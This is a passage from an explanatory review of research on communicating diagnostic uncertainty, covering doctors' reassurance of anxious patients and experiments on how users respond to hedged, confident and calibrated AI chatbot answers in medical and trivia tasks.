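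Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues (2022), in *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, reviewed 19 studies, including imagined and real visits. In one experiment with imagined visits, 71 American parents judged a doctor's explanation of three weeks of abdominal pain. They expressed less trust in a doctor who openly said they were "not sure" than in one who implied doubt by saying "most likely" or naming several possible diseases. They also thought the openly unsure doctor was less competent and were less inclined to follow the advice.

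Studies of real practice found less of a penalty. One surveyed 4,746 patients and recorded 100 doctors during visits from actors posing as patients. Doctors who said "I don't know" did not get lower ratings for trust or knowledge. Gordon and colleagues (2000), in *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters*, recorded clinic visits and heard doctors express doubt in 71% of them. Patients were more satisfied when doctors did so more often, but this link was not independent of what else happened in the visit. Doctors who voiced more doubt also gave more information, spoke more positively and did more to involve the patient.

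Those habits may protect a doctor's standing. A written scenario usually presents the admission almost alone, while a real doctor can follow it with an explanation and a plan. The studies of real visits can't settle this, though, because the doctors chose whom to be open with. Gordon and colleagues found that doctors expressed more doubt to patients who were better educated, wanted more information and asked more questions, and those patients may have welcomed it.

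Some doctors sound surer than they are because they want to comfort people. The 2021 review by Cox and colleagues describes interviews with 11 family doctors in New Zealand about back pain, which often has no identifiable cause. The doctors saw patients as intolerant of uncertainty. Some gave a specific diagnosis they could not support, partly to reassure the patient and partly to reassure themselves. Patients' confidence fell in the studies of spoken doubt, but that doesn't show that they wanted comfort, since they may have wanted a doctor who knew the answer.

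### A more worrying doctor whom most viewers preferred

To separate the two, researchers have to measure worry and preference in the same people. Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, did this with 111 members of the British public. Each person watched two videos of a doctor speaking to the camera. The doctor expressed a good deal of doubt about the diagnosis in one video and none in the other, but otherwise used the same words and manner.

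In this randomised crossover study, every viewer watched both versions in random order. The researchers also randomly assigned each viewer one of two medical problems, a headache or a change in bowel habit. After each video, viewers rated the doctor and their own worry from 0 to 10. After both, they said which they preferred and why, then filled in the 12-item questionnaire on intolerance of uncertainty. The questionnaire came last so that it would not prompt them to think about uncertainty while watching.

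Of the 111 viewers, 71 preferred the doctor who voiced more doubt. The researchers estimate the share in the wider population at 64%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 73%. The preference held for both the headache (39 of 57 viewers) and the bowel symptoms (32 of 54). It was stronger among viewers who saw the more uncertain doctor first (40 of 56) than second (31 of 55), but chance could explain the difference.

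The same video raised viewers' worry by an average of 1.14 points. Their average trust was 0.17 points higher for the more uncertain doctor, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.65, so any average loss of trust was probably less than a third of a point. The researchers also detected no change in satisfaction or perceived competence.

Most of these viewers did not choose the other doctor, who gave them less to worry about, which suggests that people don't simply prefer whatever worries them least. A few commented on this conflict, including one who said that the fuller account was more worrying but added, "I would always rather know the full truth". Others found the doubt reassuring, because a doctor who mentions cancer and explains why it is unlikely has clearly thought of it. They said that if the doctor hadn't mentioned it, they would have wondered whether anyone had checked.

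Some of the 40 viewers who preferred the more certain doctor gave reasons that fit the comfort explanation well. One felt nervous because the doctor said cancer was unlikely "but they didn't say it definitely wasn't". Another thought the additional detail would be frightening and lead to overthinking. So a majority can prefer openness while a sizeable minority want the doubt left out, at least in part because it frightens them.

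The most common reason for preferring the more uncertain doctor was a wish to be better informed. To voice doubt about a diagnosis, the doctor had to name the other possibilities and explain what the tests could and could not rule out, so the more uncertain video also gave viewers more information. This weakens the comparison, because viewers may have chosen that video for the explanations and only tolerated the doubt. The study can't show how they would have rated a doctor who just said "probably" without the explanations.

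The researchers found no evidence that intolerance of uncertainty affected viewers' preferences or their worry. That counts against the comfort explanation, but the study was too small to test it well. They had chosen the sample size to detect an average one-point difference between the two videos, which is easier than detecting a difference between two types of viewer. If 72% of the more tolerant half and only 56% of the less tolerant half had preferred the openly uncertain doctor, that 16-point gap would still have fallen just short of statistical significance, with about 55 people in each half.

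The viewers also weren't patients. They watched a doctor talk about someone else's headache, knew nothing depended on it, and could not ask questions. Intolerance of uncertainty may matter more when people are in danger themselves. About two-thirds of the viewers were over 50 and more than three-quarters had a degree, although the researchers found no difference in preference by education. People who volunteer for a study of medical communication may also be unusually keen on explanations. The study is good evidence that worry and preference can diverge, but weak evidence of how a frightened person alone with a symptom would react. Cox and colleagues nevertheless conclude that doctors should lean towards openness, an ethical argument discussed in a later section.

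### When admitted doubt costs trust

Of the possible replies to the woman with the lump, "I'm not sure, but I think it's harmless" is closest to the wording that most lowered trust in advisers and doctors. "About nine in ten lumps like this are harmless, and an examination will show whether yours is" gives her the odds and a way to find out. This reply should reduce trust much less, if the findings on sports forecasts also apply to medicine.

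People's expectations also affect how they judge admitted doubt. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment on climate change in which people who saw science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty than people who saw it as a search for absolute truths. Similarly, a patient will take "we need a scan" as a weakness in the doctor if they think doctors can usually diagnose a lump by touch, but as ordinary care if they know that doctors often can't.

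A listener may also suspect that a speaker who expresses doubt is being tactful. Pighin and Bonnefon (2011) discuss how patients interpret "possible" when a doctor uses it to introduce bad news. People who thought the doctor was being tactful also thought the bad outcome very likely, while people who took the word literally did not. "It's possible that this is cancer" may therefore alarm a patient who trusts her doctor completely, because she assumes the doctor already knows it is cancer and is being kind. A percentage is less likely to raise that suspicion.

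These conditions all concern what listeners infer about the speaker's knowledge, honesty and motives, and none depends on certainty being soothing. The clearest penalty for "I am not sure" came from people forecasting baseball and basketball games, who had a little money at stake and nothing to fear.

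## What medical reassurance does to worry

Doctors often try to calm patients with unexplained symptoms through reassurance, which means telling a worried person that what they fear is absent or unlikely. In *‘No need to worry’*, Giroldi, Veldhuijzen and colleagues (2014) cite an estimate that reassurance features in 70% of family doctors' consultations. Researchers have followed reassured patients for weeks, and in one study for a year, so their work can show how long the comfort of a confident answer lasts.

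Giroldi and colleagues showed 27 Dutch family doctors videos of their own consultations and asked how they reassured people. Some methods involved telling patients about doubts over a diagnosis, which the doctors thought built trust. That is hard to combine, for the same patient, with other methods they described, which involved looking certain and keeping any doubts private so that no new worry would displace a comforting conclusion.

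### A trial of confident consultations

The best evidence for sounding sure comes from Bruce Thomas, a family doctor who tried it on his own patients. According to the health researcher Jeremy Howick, Thomas believed that a positive manner might please patients but did nothing for their health, and a more optimistic colleague challenged him to test this.

*General practice consultations* (1987) reports a trial of 200 patients who had symptoms but no abnormal physical signs, and whom Thomas could not definitely diagnose. He drew a card for each patient to decide what to tell them. If the card said "positive", he told the patient that he knew exactly what was wrong and that they would be better in a few days, or that the medicine would definitely help very soon. If it said "negative", he told them, "I cannot be certain what is the matter with you," and if he prescribed anything, he added that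 he wasn't sure it would work.

Two weeks later, 64% of the patients who had the positive consultation had got better, compared with 39% of the others. The two groups also differed in satisfaction. Whether Thomas treated the patients made little difference, as 53% of those he treated got better and so did 50% of those he didn't.

His confidence was unwarranted, since he claimed to know exactly what was wrong with people he could not diagnose, and more than a third of those who heard the optimistic version had not recovered after two weeks. The trial is therefore a rare direct test of overclaiming, which appears to have helped patients.

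Other explanations are possible. Howick points out that Thomas knew which consultation each patient was getting, which could have influenced the results. There was also no neutral consultation, so the gap of 25 percentage points may partly reflect harm from the negative one. In that version, patients who got no prescription heard the bleak message that the doctor didn't know what was wrong "and therefore I will give you no treatment". Thomas also measured recovery rather than relief from worry.

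Knipschild and Arntz (2005), in *Pain patients in a randomized trial did not show a significant effect*, repeated the experiment with 128 patients, but had the doctors express doubt more kindly. All the patients were told that they probably had no serious underlying disease. Half also got a clear diagnosis and a promise that they would soon be better. The other half heard that the doctor did not know exactly what was wrong, and that they should come back if necessary.

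The two groups recovered at almost the same rate. The hazard ratio, which would be 1 if the rates were identical, was 0.97, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.41. Knipschild and Arntz acknowledge that this interval is compatible with a modest benefit. They suspect that patients mainly want to know that they have nothing serious and often miss what the doctor says next. If so, "probably" did little harm here, although people marked it down in sports forecasts.

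Later research on optimism is mixed. Howick reports that he and his colleagues pooled 12 randomised trials and found that positive language reduced pain by about as much as drugs do. But when they left out the trials most prone to bias, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

Bishop, Becque and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger trial in *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners*. They offered practitioners at 25 general practices in England and Wales less than an hour of online training in empathy and realistic optimism, while practitioners at another 28 practices carried on as usual. The training made practitioners more confident in their communication, but it made no detectable difference to the 1,682 patients' pain or to how well those patients felt able to cope. Such short training may not have changed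 what practitioners said enough to test whether optimism itself helps.

Optimism may also do least for the patients who most need comfort. *Raising positive expectations helps patients with minor ailments* concludes that family doctors generally help when they are both clear and optimistic about a complaint, but patients who arrived feeling low seemed less affected. The study observed ordinary visits, so it can't establish that the doctors' manner caused the difference.

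### When a test finds nothing

A normal test result gives a doctor a better reason to sound confident. Rolfe and Burton pooled 14 randomised trials that compared patients who had diagnostic tests with patients who did not. *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients* (Petrie and Sherriff, 2013) summarises the findings. All 3,828 patients had symptoms that were unlikely to mean serious disease, with a probability of roughly 0.5% to 3% according to TheNNT's *Diagnostic Testing in Low Pretest Probability Patients for Patient Reassurance*.

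| Outcome | Number of trials | Tested compared with untested patients (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about illness | 3 | Odds ratio 0.87 (0.55 to 1.39) |
| General anxiety | 2 | Difference of 0.06 standard deviations (−0.16 to 0.28) |
| Continuing symptoms | 10 | Odds ratio 0.99 (0.85 to 1.15) |
| Later visits to a doctor | 11 | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.62 to 0.96) |

An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common among tested patients. Only the fall in later visits was statistically significant, and it was small. Doctors would have to test about 20 people to prevent one visit, according to a paper on back pain quoted by the health policy blog The Incidental Economist.

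Petrie and Sherriff conclude that normal test results are ineffective at reassuring patients, which goes somewhat further than the data. The trials compared tested patients with untested ones, so they show how much reassurance a test adds but can't show whether worry fell in both groups, as it may have. Only three trials measured worry about illness, and their combined result is compatible with either a useful reduction in worry or an increase.

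Still, a test that rules out one disease can leave the symptom unexplained. Petrie and Sherriff note that some patients take a normal result to mean "the doctor hasn't found what is wrong yet". *Opening Pandora's box* studied 40 people referred for an ultrasound scan of the heart. All ten who were referred because of symptoms stayed anxious after a normal scan. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a 2026 review, describes patients who felt anxious or confused even about normal results, particularly when the results came without an explanation.

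People without symptoms may be easier to reassure. *Psychological and Behavioral Impact of Participation in Ovarian Cancer Screening* describes 560 women at average risk who had a normal result from a routine scan. Four months later, they were less distressed about ovarian cancer than before the scan and reported more positive feelings, but their negative feelings and general distress, such as depression, had not changed. The study had no comparison group of unscreened women, and the women gave their first answers immediately before the scan, when they may have been unusually worried.

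Some people with symptoms also get lasting relief. In interviews for *Satisfaction is not all*, patients described worries they had almost forgotten once a doctor refuted the cause. One patient, a 73-year-old man, had felt extra heartbeats and feared he would need a pacemaker. His doctor told him that he didn't need one and that the extra beats would probably go away, and he seems to have been content without a firmer promise.

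### Relief that lasted less than a day

An average across all patients can hide a group whose worry returns. In *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy*, Lucock, Morley and colleagues (1997) looked for such a group among people having a gastroscopy, in which a doctor examines the stomach with a camera passed down the throat. They recruited 60 patients and excluded 10 whose results did not rule out serious disease. The other 50 rated their worry and how strongly they believed that something was seriously wrong. They did this before the procedure, straight after hearing the result, and a day, a week, a month and a year later.

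The same experienced consultant firmly reassured all 50 patients. Thirty-four understood him to mean that there was "definitely nothing wrong", which was also how he rated his own message, and 49 said they felt reassured.

Worry fell immediately after the consultation in patients with low, medium and high health anxiety. But within 24 hours the third with the highest health anxiety were, on average, almost as worried as before, and they still were a year later. The low and medium groups were still less worried after a month, but after a year most of the differences from their starting levels were no longer statistically significant.

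Even well-founded certainty relieved the most health-anxious patients only briefly. The consultant had just looked inside their stomachs, so he had far better grounds for saying "definitely" than a chatbot has when someone types a description of a lump.

These patients may also have heard a weaker message than he intended. In a companion paper, *Biased perception and recall of reassurance in medical patients* (1998), Lucock, White and colleagues tested whether people with high health anxiety perceive and remember reassurance as less reassuring than the doctor thought it was. The difference they found was still present after a month but not after a year, and they called the evidence preliminary. If it holds up, a doctor who chooses stronger words can't be sure that the patient will perceive or remember them as intended.

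The gastroscopy study was small and had no group that went without reassurance, so part of the immediate drop in worry may have been relief that the procedure was over. The researchers also chose some of the analyses after seeing the results. The link between health anxiety and later worry is more persuasive, because it remained after the researchers allowed for general anxiety. The correlation was 0.45 after a week and 0.70 after a month, but by the end of the year it had fallen to 0.30 and was no longer statistically significant.

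### Cancer patients in remission

People who have recovered from cancer live with doubt, because no doctor can rule out that the disease will return. Stark, Kiely and colleagues (2004), in *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, followed 95 outpatients in Leeds who were in remission from breast or testicular cancer. The researchers recorded two consecutive consultations with each patient and classified what was said, clause by clause. Patients completed an anxiety questionnaire before the first consultation, straight after it, a week later and before the second consultation.

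Of the 190 consultations, 97% contained some reassurance. Doctors made simple statements such as "don't worry" in 72% of them and explained the cause of a symptom in 60%. They offered a plan, such as further tests, in 38%. They gave reassurance before the patient had raised a concern, such as "you look well", in 49%.

Patients' anxiety fell after the first consultation but had returned to its original level by the next. The fall was unrelated to the amount or kind of reassurance the doctor gave. Patients may have felt better just because the appointment was over, and worse again because another was coming.

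The later changes varied more. Patients who were already very anxious tended to be less anxious by the next appointment if they had received little unprompted reassurance, and more anxious if they had received more. It made little difference among calmer patients. Across the whole group, the link between unprompted reassurance and rising anxiety was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for other factors. Patients whose doctors had offered a plan were also more anxious a week later, perhaps because they now had a promised test to wait for.

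This was an observational study, so it can't show that reassurance made anyone worse. Doctors might have sensed that some patients were struggling and reassured them more. Stark and colleagues found little relation between patients' anxiety scores and how often doctors volunteered reassurance, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. They also examined several kinds of reassurance at several times, and with so many comparisons some links will appear by chance. There is firmer evidence that patients were no less anxious by their next consultation, even though nearly every consultation included reassurance.

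### The cycle of reassurance seeking

Warwick and Salkovskis, who study and treat health anxiety, offer an explanation of why some people keep asking. Their account is cognitive-behavioural, meaning that it concerns how people interpret events and what their own actions teach them. Suppose a doctor has examined the woman's breast lump and found it harmless, but she is prone to health anxiety. The cycle would then run as follows:

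1. She feels the lump again in the shower and takes it as a sign of cancer.
2. The thought frightens her, so she asks her doctor, her sister or the internet about it.
3. She hears that the lump is harmless, and her fear quickly subsides.
4. She goes on checking her body, and doubt returns. The doctor may have missed something, or she may have described the lump badly. If she has a high intolerance of uncertainty, even a tiny remaining risk may be enough to upset her.
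5. Asking helped last time, so she asks again.

Psychologists call the learning in the last step negative reinforcement, in which people repeat an action because it removes something unpleasant. Phobias persist in a similar way. Someone afraid of dogs feels better after crossing the road to avoid one, but never finds out that the fear would have passed anyway. Reassurance may likewise keep an anxious person from learning to live with a small doubt. AusDoc's *5 ways to help patients with health anxiety* quotes researchers who compare reassurance to "an addictive drug" that works at once and soon wears off.

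Reassurance also misleads the doctor. Lucock and colleagues point out that a doctor sees the patient's relief, concludes that the reassurance worked and gives more of it next time. Hospital specialists may never see the worry return. If these patients had been asked to rate the consultation as they left, they would have answered when they were calmest.

Some doctors know the relief may fade but reassure people anyway. *Gastroscopy for dyspepsia* describes interviews with family doctors and stomach specialists who arranged gastroscopies for patients at low risk of serious disease. They knew the procedure might not reassure people for long, but feared that refusing it would harm their relationship with the patient. In *Balancing efficiency and misinterpretation*, a 2026 interview study, one family doctor thought it acceptable to describe results "a bit more positively than they technically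 are" if that helped. This doctor would rather praise normal blood test results than add that cancer could not be ruled out.

Researchers have tested some parts of the cycle more thoroughly than others. The gastroscopy study supports the third and fourth steps, since worry fell and then returned in the patients with high health anxiety. The Leeds study provides some evidence of repeated asking. Patients in the top third for health anxiety mentioned an average of 2.3 symptoms per consultation, compared with 1.3 for the rest, and health anxiety also predicted how many symptoms patients raised at the second visit. But the researchers counted every mention of a symptom as reassurance seeking, and someone who has had cancer has good reason to mention a new pain.

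Neither study tested the central claim that relief from one answer makes the next question more likely. A proper test would randomly give or withhold reassurance among anxious people and count how often each group asked again. The trials pooled by Rolfe and Burton come closest, and patients who had medical tests made slightly fewer later visits, which is evidence against the claim. However, those trials did not single out people with high health anxiety, and the theory predicts a cycle only for a minority. Stark and colleagues stress that asking for reassurance is a problem only when it becomes a lasting, repetitive way of coping.

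Appointments also limit how often a patient can ask a doctor, while a chatbot will answer the same question many times in one night.

### Explanation and simple comfort

*Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions* summarises a systematic review in which Pincus and colleagues divided reassurance into four parts: gathering information, building a relationship, generic reassurance and cognitive reassurance. Generic reassurance is a general statement such as "you'll be fine". Together with warmth and empathy, it is often called affective reassurance, because it works on feelings directly. Cognitive reassurance tries to change patients' beliefs by helping them understand the cause of a symptom and what to expect. According to Giroldi and colleagues, the review supported cognitive reassurance for patients with unexplained pain.

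"This is definitely not cancer, so please stop worrying" is almost pure affective reassurance. It can ease fear without telling the woman what the lump is. *Developing and testing a measure of consultation-based reassurance* defines reassurance as successful only if the patient's behaviour, understanding or thoughts change, so an hour of feeling better would not be enough.

The two kinds of reassurance may suit different people. *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes* (2018) followed patients with low back pain for three months after they saw a family doctor. Those who reported more generic reassurance felt better able to cope after the visit and had slightly less pain three months later. More generic reassurance also went with less depression among patients at low psychological risk, but with more depression among those at high risk. The doctors did not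 give reassurance at random, so they may have offered more of it to the high-risk patients who were already doing badly.

A randomised trial gives better evidence that explanation helps. Petrie, Müller and colleagues (2007), in *Effect of providing information about normal test results on patients' reassurance*, recruited 92 people with chest pain who were about to have an exercise test of the heart. A control group received the clinic's usual information sheet. A second group read a pamphlet about what the test could show and what else might cause the pain. A third read the pamphlet and also talked briefly with a psychologist afterwards.

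The psychologist told patients that many people with chest pain worry about their hearts, and that a normal result would mean their risk of coronary disease was as low as anyone else's. The psychologist also said that pain from another cause is still real, and that many of the other causes are less serious. This explanation gave patients a way to make sense of a normal result before they received one. It was no more emphatic than "your heart is fine", and it did not promise zero risk.

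Afterwards the researchers excluded 15 people whose tests were positive. The others rated their reassurance on five questions, and the researchers counted anyone who scored above the median for the whole sample as reassured. A month after the test, 69% of the discussion group were reassured, compared with 40% of those who had only the pamphlet and 35% of the control group. Four patients in the discussion group (17%) still had chest pain, as did seven in the pamphlet group (28%) and nine in the control group (36%). The trial was small, and Petrie and colleagues call it a proof of principle.

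A British trial did not confirm the value of the discussion. Hicks, Cocks and colleagues (2014), in *An intervention to reassure patients about test results*, gave 120 people at a Manchester chest pain clinic a similar pamphlet, and a nurse also talked through it with half of them. Average reassurance scores were 34.2 with the discussion and 33.7 without it after a month, and 35.3 and 35.9 after six months. About a quarter of these patients turned out to have heart disease or had no final diagnosis of non-cardiac pain, and a nurse may have been less persuasive than a psychologist. Every patient received the pamphlet, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

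The New Zealand control group averaged 35.8 on the five questions straight after the test. The patients whom Hicks and colleagues describe as highly reassured answered the same questions, and scored slightly lower than that after a month and about the same after six months. The pamphlet may therefore have achieved little, although the comparison is rough because the two studies had different mixes of patients.

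Evidence from other complaints is encouraging but uneven. Weiland, Van de Kraats and colleagues (2012), in *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms*, found only eight suitable studies. In one, neurologists used a leaflet and a set procedure to explain seizures with a psychological cause to 50 patients, most of whom had previously been diagnosed with epilepsy. Within three months, seizures had fallen by more than half in 63% of patients. The study had no comparison group, so some might have improved without the explanation.

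Structured education from trained practitioners also reassured people with back pain more than usual care did, according to the paper quoted by The Incidental Economist. About 17 people would have to receive this education to prevent one later visit, compared with 20 for a diagnostic test. A brief explanation is not always enough, however. *What do guidelines and systematic reviews tell us*, a 2017 review of care for unexplained symptoms, found no benefit for patients in trials where family doctors suggested a different cause for the symptoms during ordinary consultations.

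An explanation may fail to reassure a patient because it addresses the wrong fear. Giroldi, Veldhuijzen and colleagues (2014), in *Doctor, please tell me it's nothing serious*, played 21 patients recordings of their own consultations and asked what had worried or reassured them. Some feared a serious disease, while others feared becoming dependent on other people or what their treatment might do to them. Patients valued hearing a clear cause for their symptoms and reasons why a serious disease didn't fit, but an answer to one fear did not necessarily help with another.

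Weiland and colleagues reviewed a study of 110 people with irritable bowel syndrome whose anxiety fell over a series of visits. One factor was how accurately the doctor had understood what patients believed was causing their symptoms. But doctors don't always learn what their patients are thinking. Several of the Dutch patients told interviewers they were worried about side effects from their medication, but none had mentioned it to the doctor.

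## How users respond to hedged and confident AI answers

If a chatbot tells the woman with the breast lump, "I'm not sure, but I think it's harmless," she might think less of the chatbot, decide not to act on its answer, form a more accurate idea of her risk, or close the page annoyed. Any of these could happen without the others, so researchers need to measure them separately.

Trust is a user's opinion of the chatbot, and reliance is whether she acts on its answer. Accuracy here means whether her own final answer or decision is right, even if the chatbot was wrong. Satisfaction is how pleased she is with the reply.

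In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), risk warnings lowered people's trust in AI for health information but did not detectably change how confident they were in their decisions about relying on it.

### Medical answers that begin with "I'm not sure"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran one of the first large experiments on hedged AI answers. They asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer unaided, and let them use any source they liked. A group of 114 got no help from AI. The rest saw answers attributed to a fictional "AI system A", which the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

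The three groups that saw AI answers differed only in how some of the answers began. For one group, every answer opened with a plain "Yes" or "No". For another, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, a randomly chosen half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| Outcome | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
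|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by 6 percentage points and raised the accuracy of people's own answers by 9. They also made people less keen to use the system, although its perceived trustworthiness hardly changed. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, in the same directions, but these could be due to chance.

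People also explained the two kinds of hedge differently. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal hedges. Those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Similarly, listeners to the sports forecasts rated advisers lower for doubting themselves but not for describing the game as uncertain.

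Impersonal hedges still worked as warnings about particular answers. People who saw them agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones. Among people who saw first-person hedges, the drop was smaller, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and not statistically significant. First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges.

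Hedging probably helped partly by leading people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. One wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google". People without AI said they searched for 92.9% of their answers, and they were the most accurate group.

The hedges improved people's accuracy because the AI was wrong half the time, so being more cautious about every answer helped. They appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, so they didn't indicate which ones to doubt. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the same caution could easily make people's answers worse.

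### What models know and what readers think they know

A model's hedges could be more informative than random ones if they reflected its internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared that confidence with readers' impressions for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models. The study estimated a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, or to its own answer being true.

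The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States. Each read AI answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. In the first experiment, the answers came with the models' default explanations, and readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% of the time for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 78% for GPT-4o. Readers' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The default explanations therefore left out much of the information about correctness in the models' probabilities.

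The overestimation may be less serious than it looks. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone used to better answers would overestimate the models' accuracy in this experiment even if their expectations were reasonable in everyday use. But that doesn't explain why participants could hardly tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

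In the second experiment, the models began their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The more confident the wording, the more likely readers thought the answer was to be right. Longer explanations also raised readers' estimates, but did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. For these answers, readers' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since no reader saw only well-matched answers, but it suggests that readers would use honest hedges if models provided them.

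The matched wording did not make readers' own answers more accurate. Participants also had to answer the exam questions themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the AI's answer. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. They could tell which answers to doubt but didn't know better ones. Kim and colleagues let people search the internet, which may be why hedges improved accuracy in their experiment. The woman with the lump can make good use of a hedge because she can have the lump examined.

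Confident wording can also discourage people from looking for mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one AI judgment about whether the behavior in an illustrated scenario was acceptable, along with the reasoning behind it. The researchers planted errors in much of the reasoning and varied its tone with words such as "might" (hedged), "likely" (neutral) and "definitely" (confident).

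Participants had about 39% lower odds of reporting an error with the confident tone than with the neutral tone. The confident tone made no detectable difference to whether they agreed with the judgment or said they would trust the system, so a survey measuring only trust would have missed the effect.

### Hedges on the wrong answers

Hedges help most when they accompany wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much the placement of hedges matters, using recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person who sees a target pattern describes the pieces needed, and an AI picks them from 24 easily confused ones. The person can't see the AI's board and has to judge from the AI's messages whether it took the right piece.

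The participants were 210 adults in the United Kingdom who had not played the game themselves. They read recorded games up to one of the AI's moves, then said what they would do in the person's place. They could accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction. Their choices had no effect on the game. The AI had picked the right piece in only about 36% of the moves.

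| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages alone, people accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. Adding a description of the piece lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, and hedging on the errors lowered it by another 21. The description gave people something to check against the instruction, without making the AI sound less sure.

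The researchers hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct moves fell only slightly, and chance could explain that drop. But no working system could place its hedges this way, because it would have to know which of its answers were wrong.

In a more realistic version, Poelitz and colleagues asked the model, GPT-4.1, how likely each piece was to be the intended one. They then hedged the moves where its answers were most spread out, which were 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the 13 correct moves dropped from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the 29 wrong moves dropped from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. They did not run a significance test on the 13 correct moves alone, so the size of that loss is uncertain.

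The overall effect of hedging depends on how often the AI is right. A participant makes a good decision by accepting a correct move or declining a wrong one. Based on the figures in the table, people who saw only descriptions made good decisions about 56% of the time, compared with 67% for those who also saw perfectly placed hedges and 54% for those who saw the model's own hedges. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten and people had accepted correct and wrong moves at the same rates, they would have made good decisions 75% of the time with descriptions alone and 59% with the model's hedges.

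However, these hedges were unusually poor. About 69% of the moves they marked were wrong, barely more than the 64% error rate across all moves. In this test, the model's stated beliefs distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than chance. The internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured was much more informative, so hedges based on it should do less harm.

### The same hedge in another language

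Readers may also respond differently to the same hedge in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each person answered 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. They saw only the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

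People relied on answers with strong intensifiers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues add that people tend to rely even more on plain statements.

Hedges are common in everyday Japanese, and GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English when prompted to express its confidence. This extra hedging may not protect Japanese users, because the same bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English. If speakers often hedge to avoid sounding too assertive, listeners have less reason to take a hedge as a warning.

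The researchers estimated the risk of relying on a wrong answer by multiplying how often people relied on intensified answers by how often such answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives about 7.5% in English (66.3% × 11.3%) and about 11.7% in Japanese (78.9% × 14.9%). These estimates are rough because the reliance figures come from geography trivia and the error rates from exam questions on many subjects. The calculation also assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally, and participants never saw the answers.

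How sure a sentence sounds doesn't always predict whether people will act on it. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked small groups of native speakers of seven languages to judge how likely an AI seemed to consider its answer correct. Japanese speakers rated the most confident answers lower than speakers of the other six languages did. Yet the bilingual participants relied on confident answers more in Japanese than in English. Both results can be right, because the two groups read different sentences and only the bilingual participants had to choose whether to rely on them.

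### When people prefer a false answer to none

A model that doesn't know can also decline to answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared reactions to true answers, false answers and refusals. Their 599 participants were American adults recruited online, and nearly three-quarters used AI tools at least a few times a week. Each participant read 18 questions with responses on everyday topics, such as what happens if you swallow gum, and rated the responses from 1 to 5.

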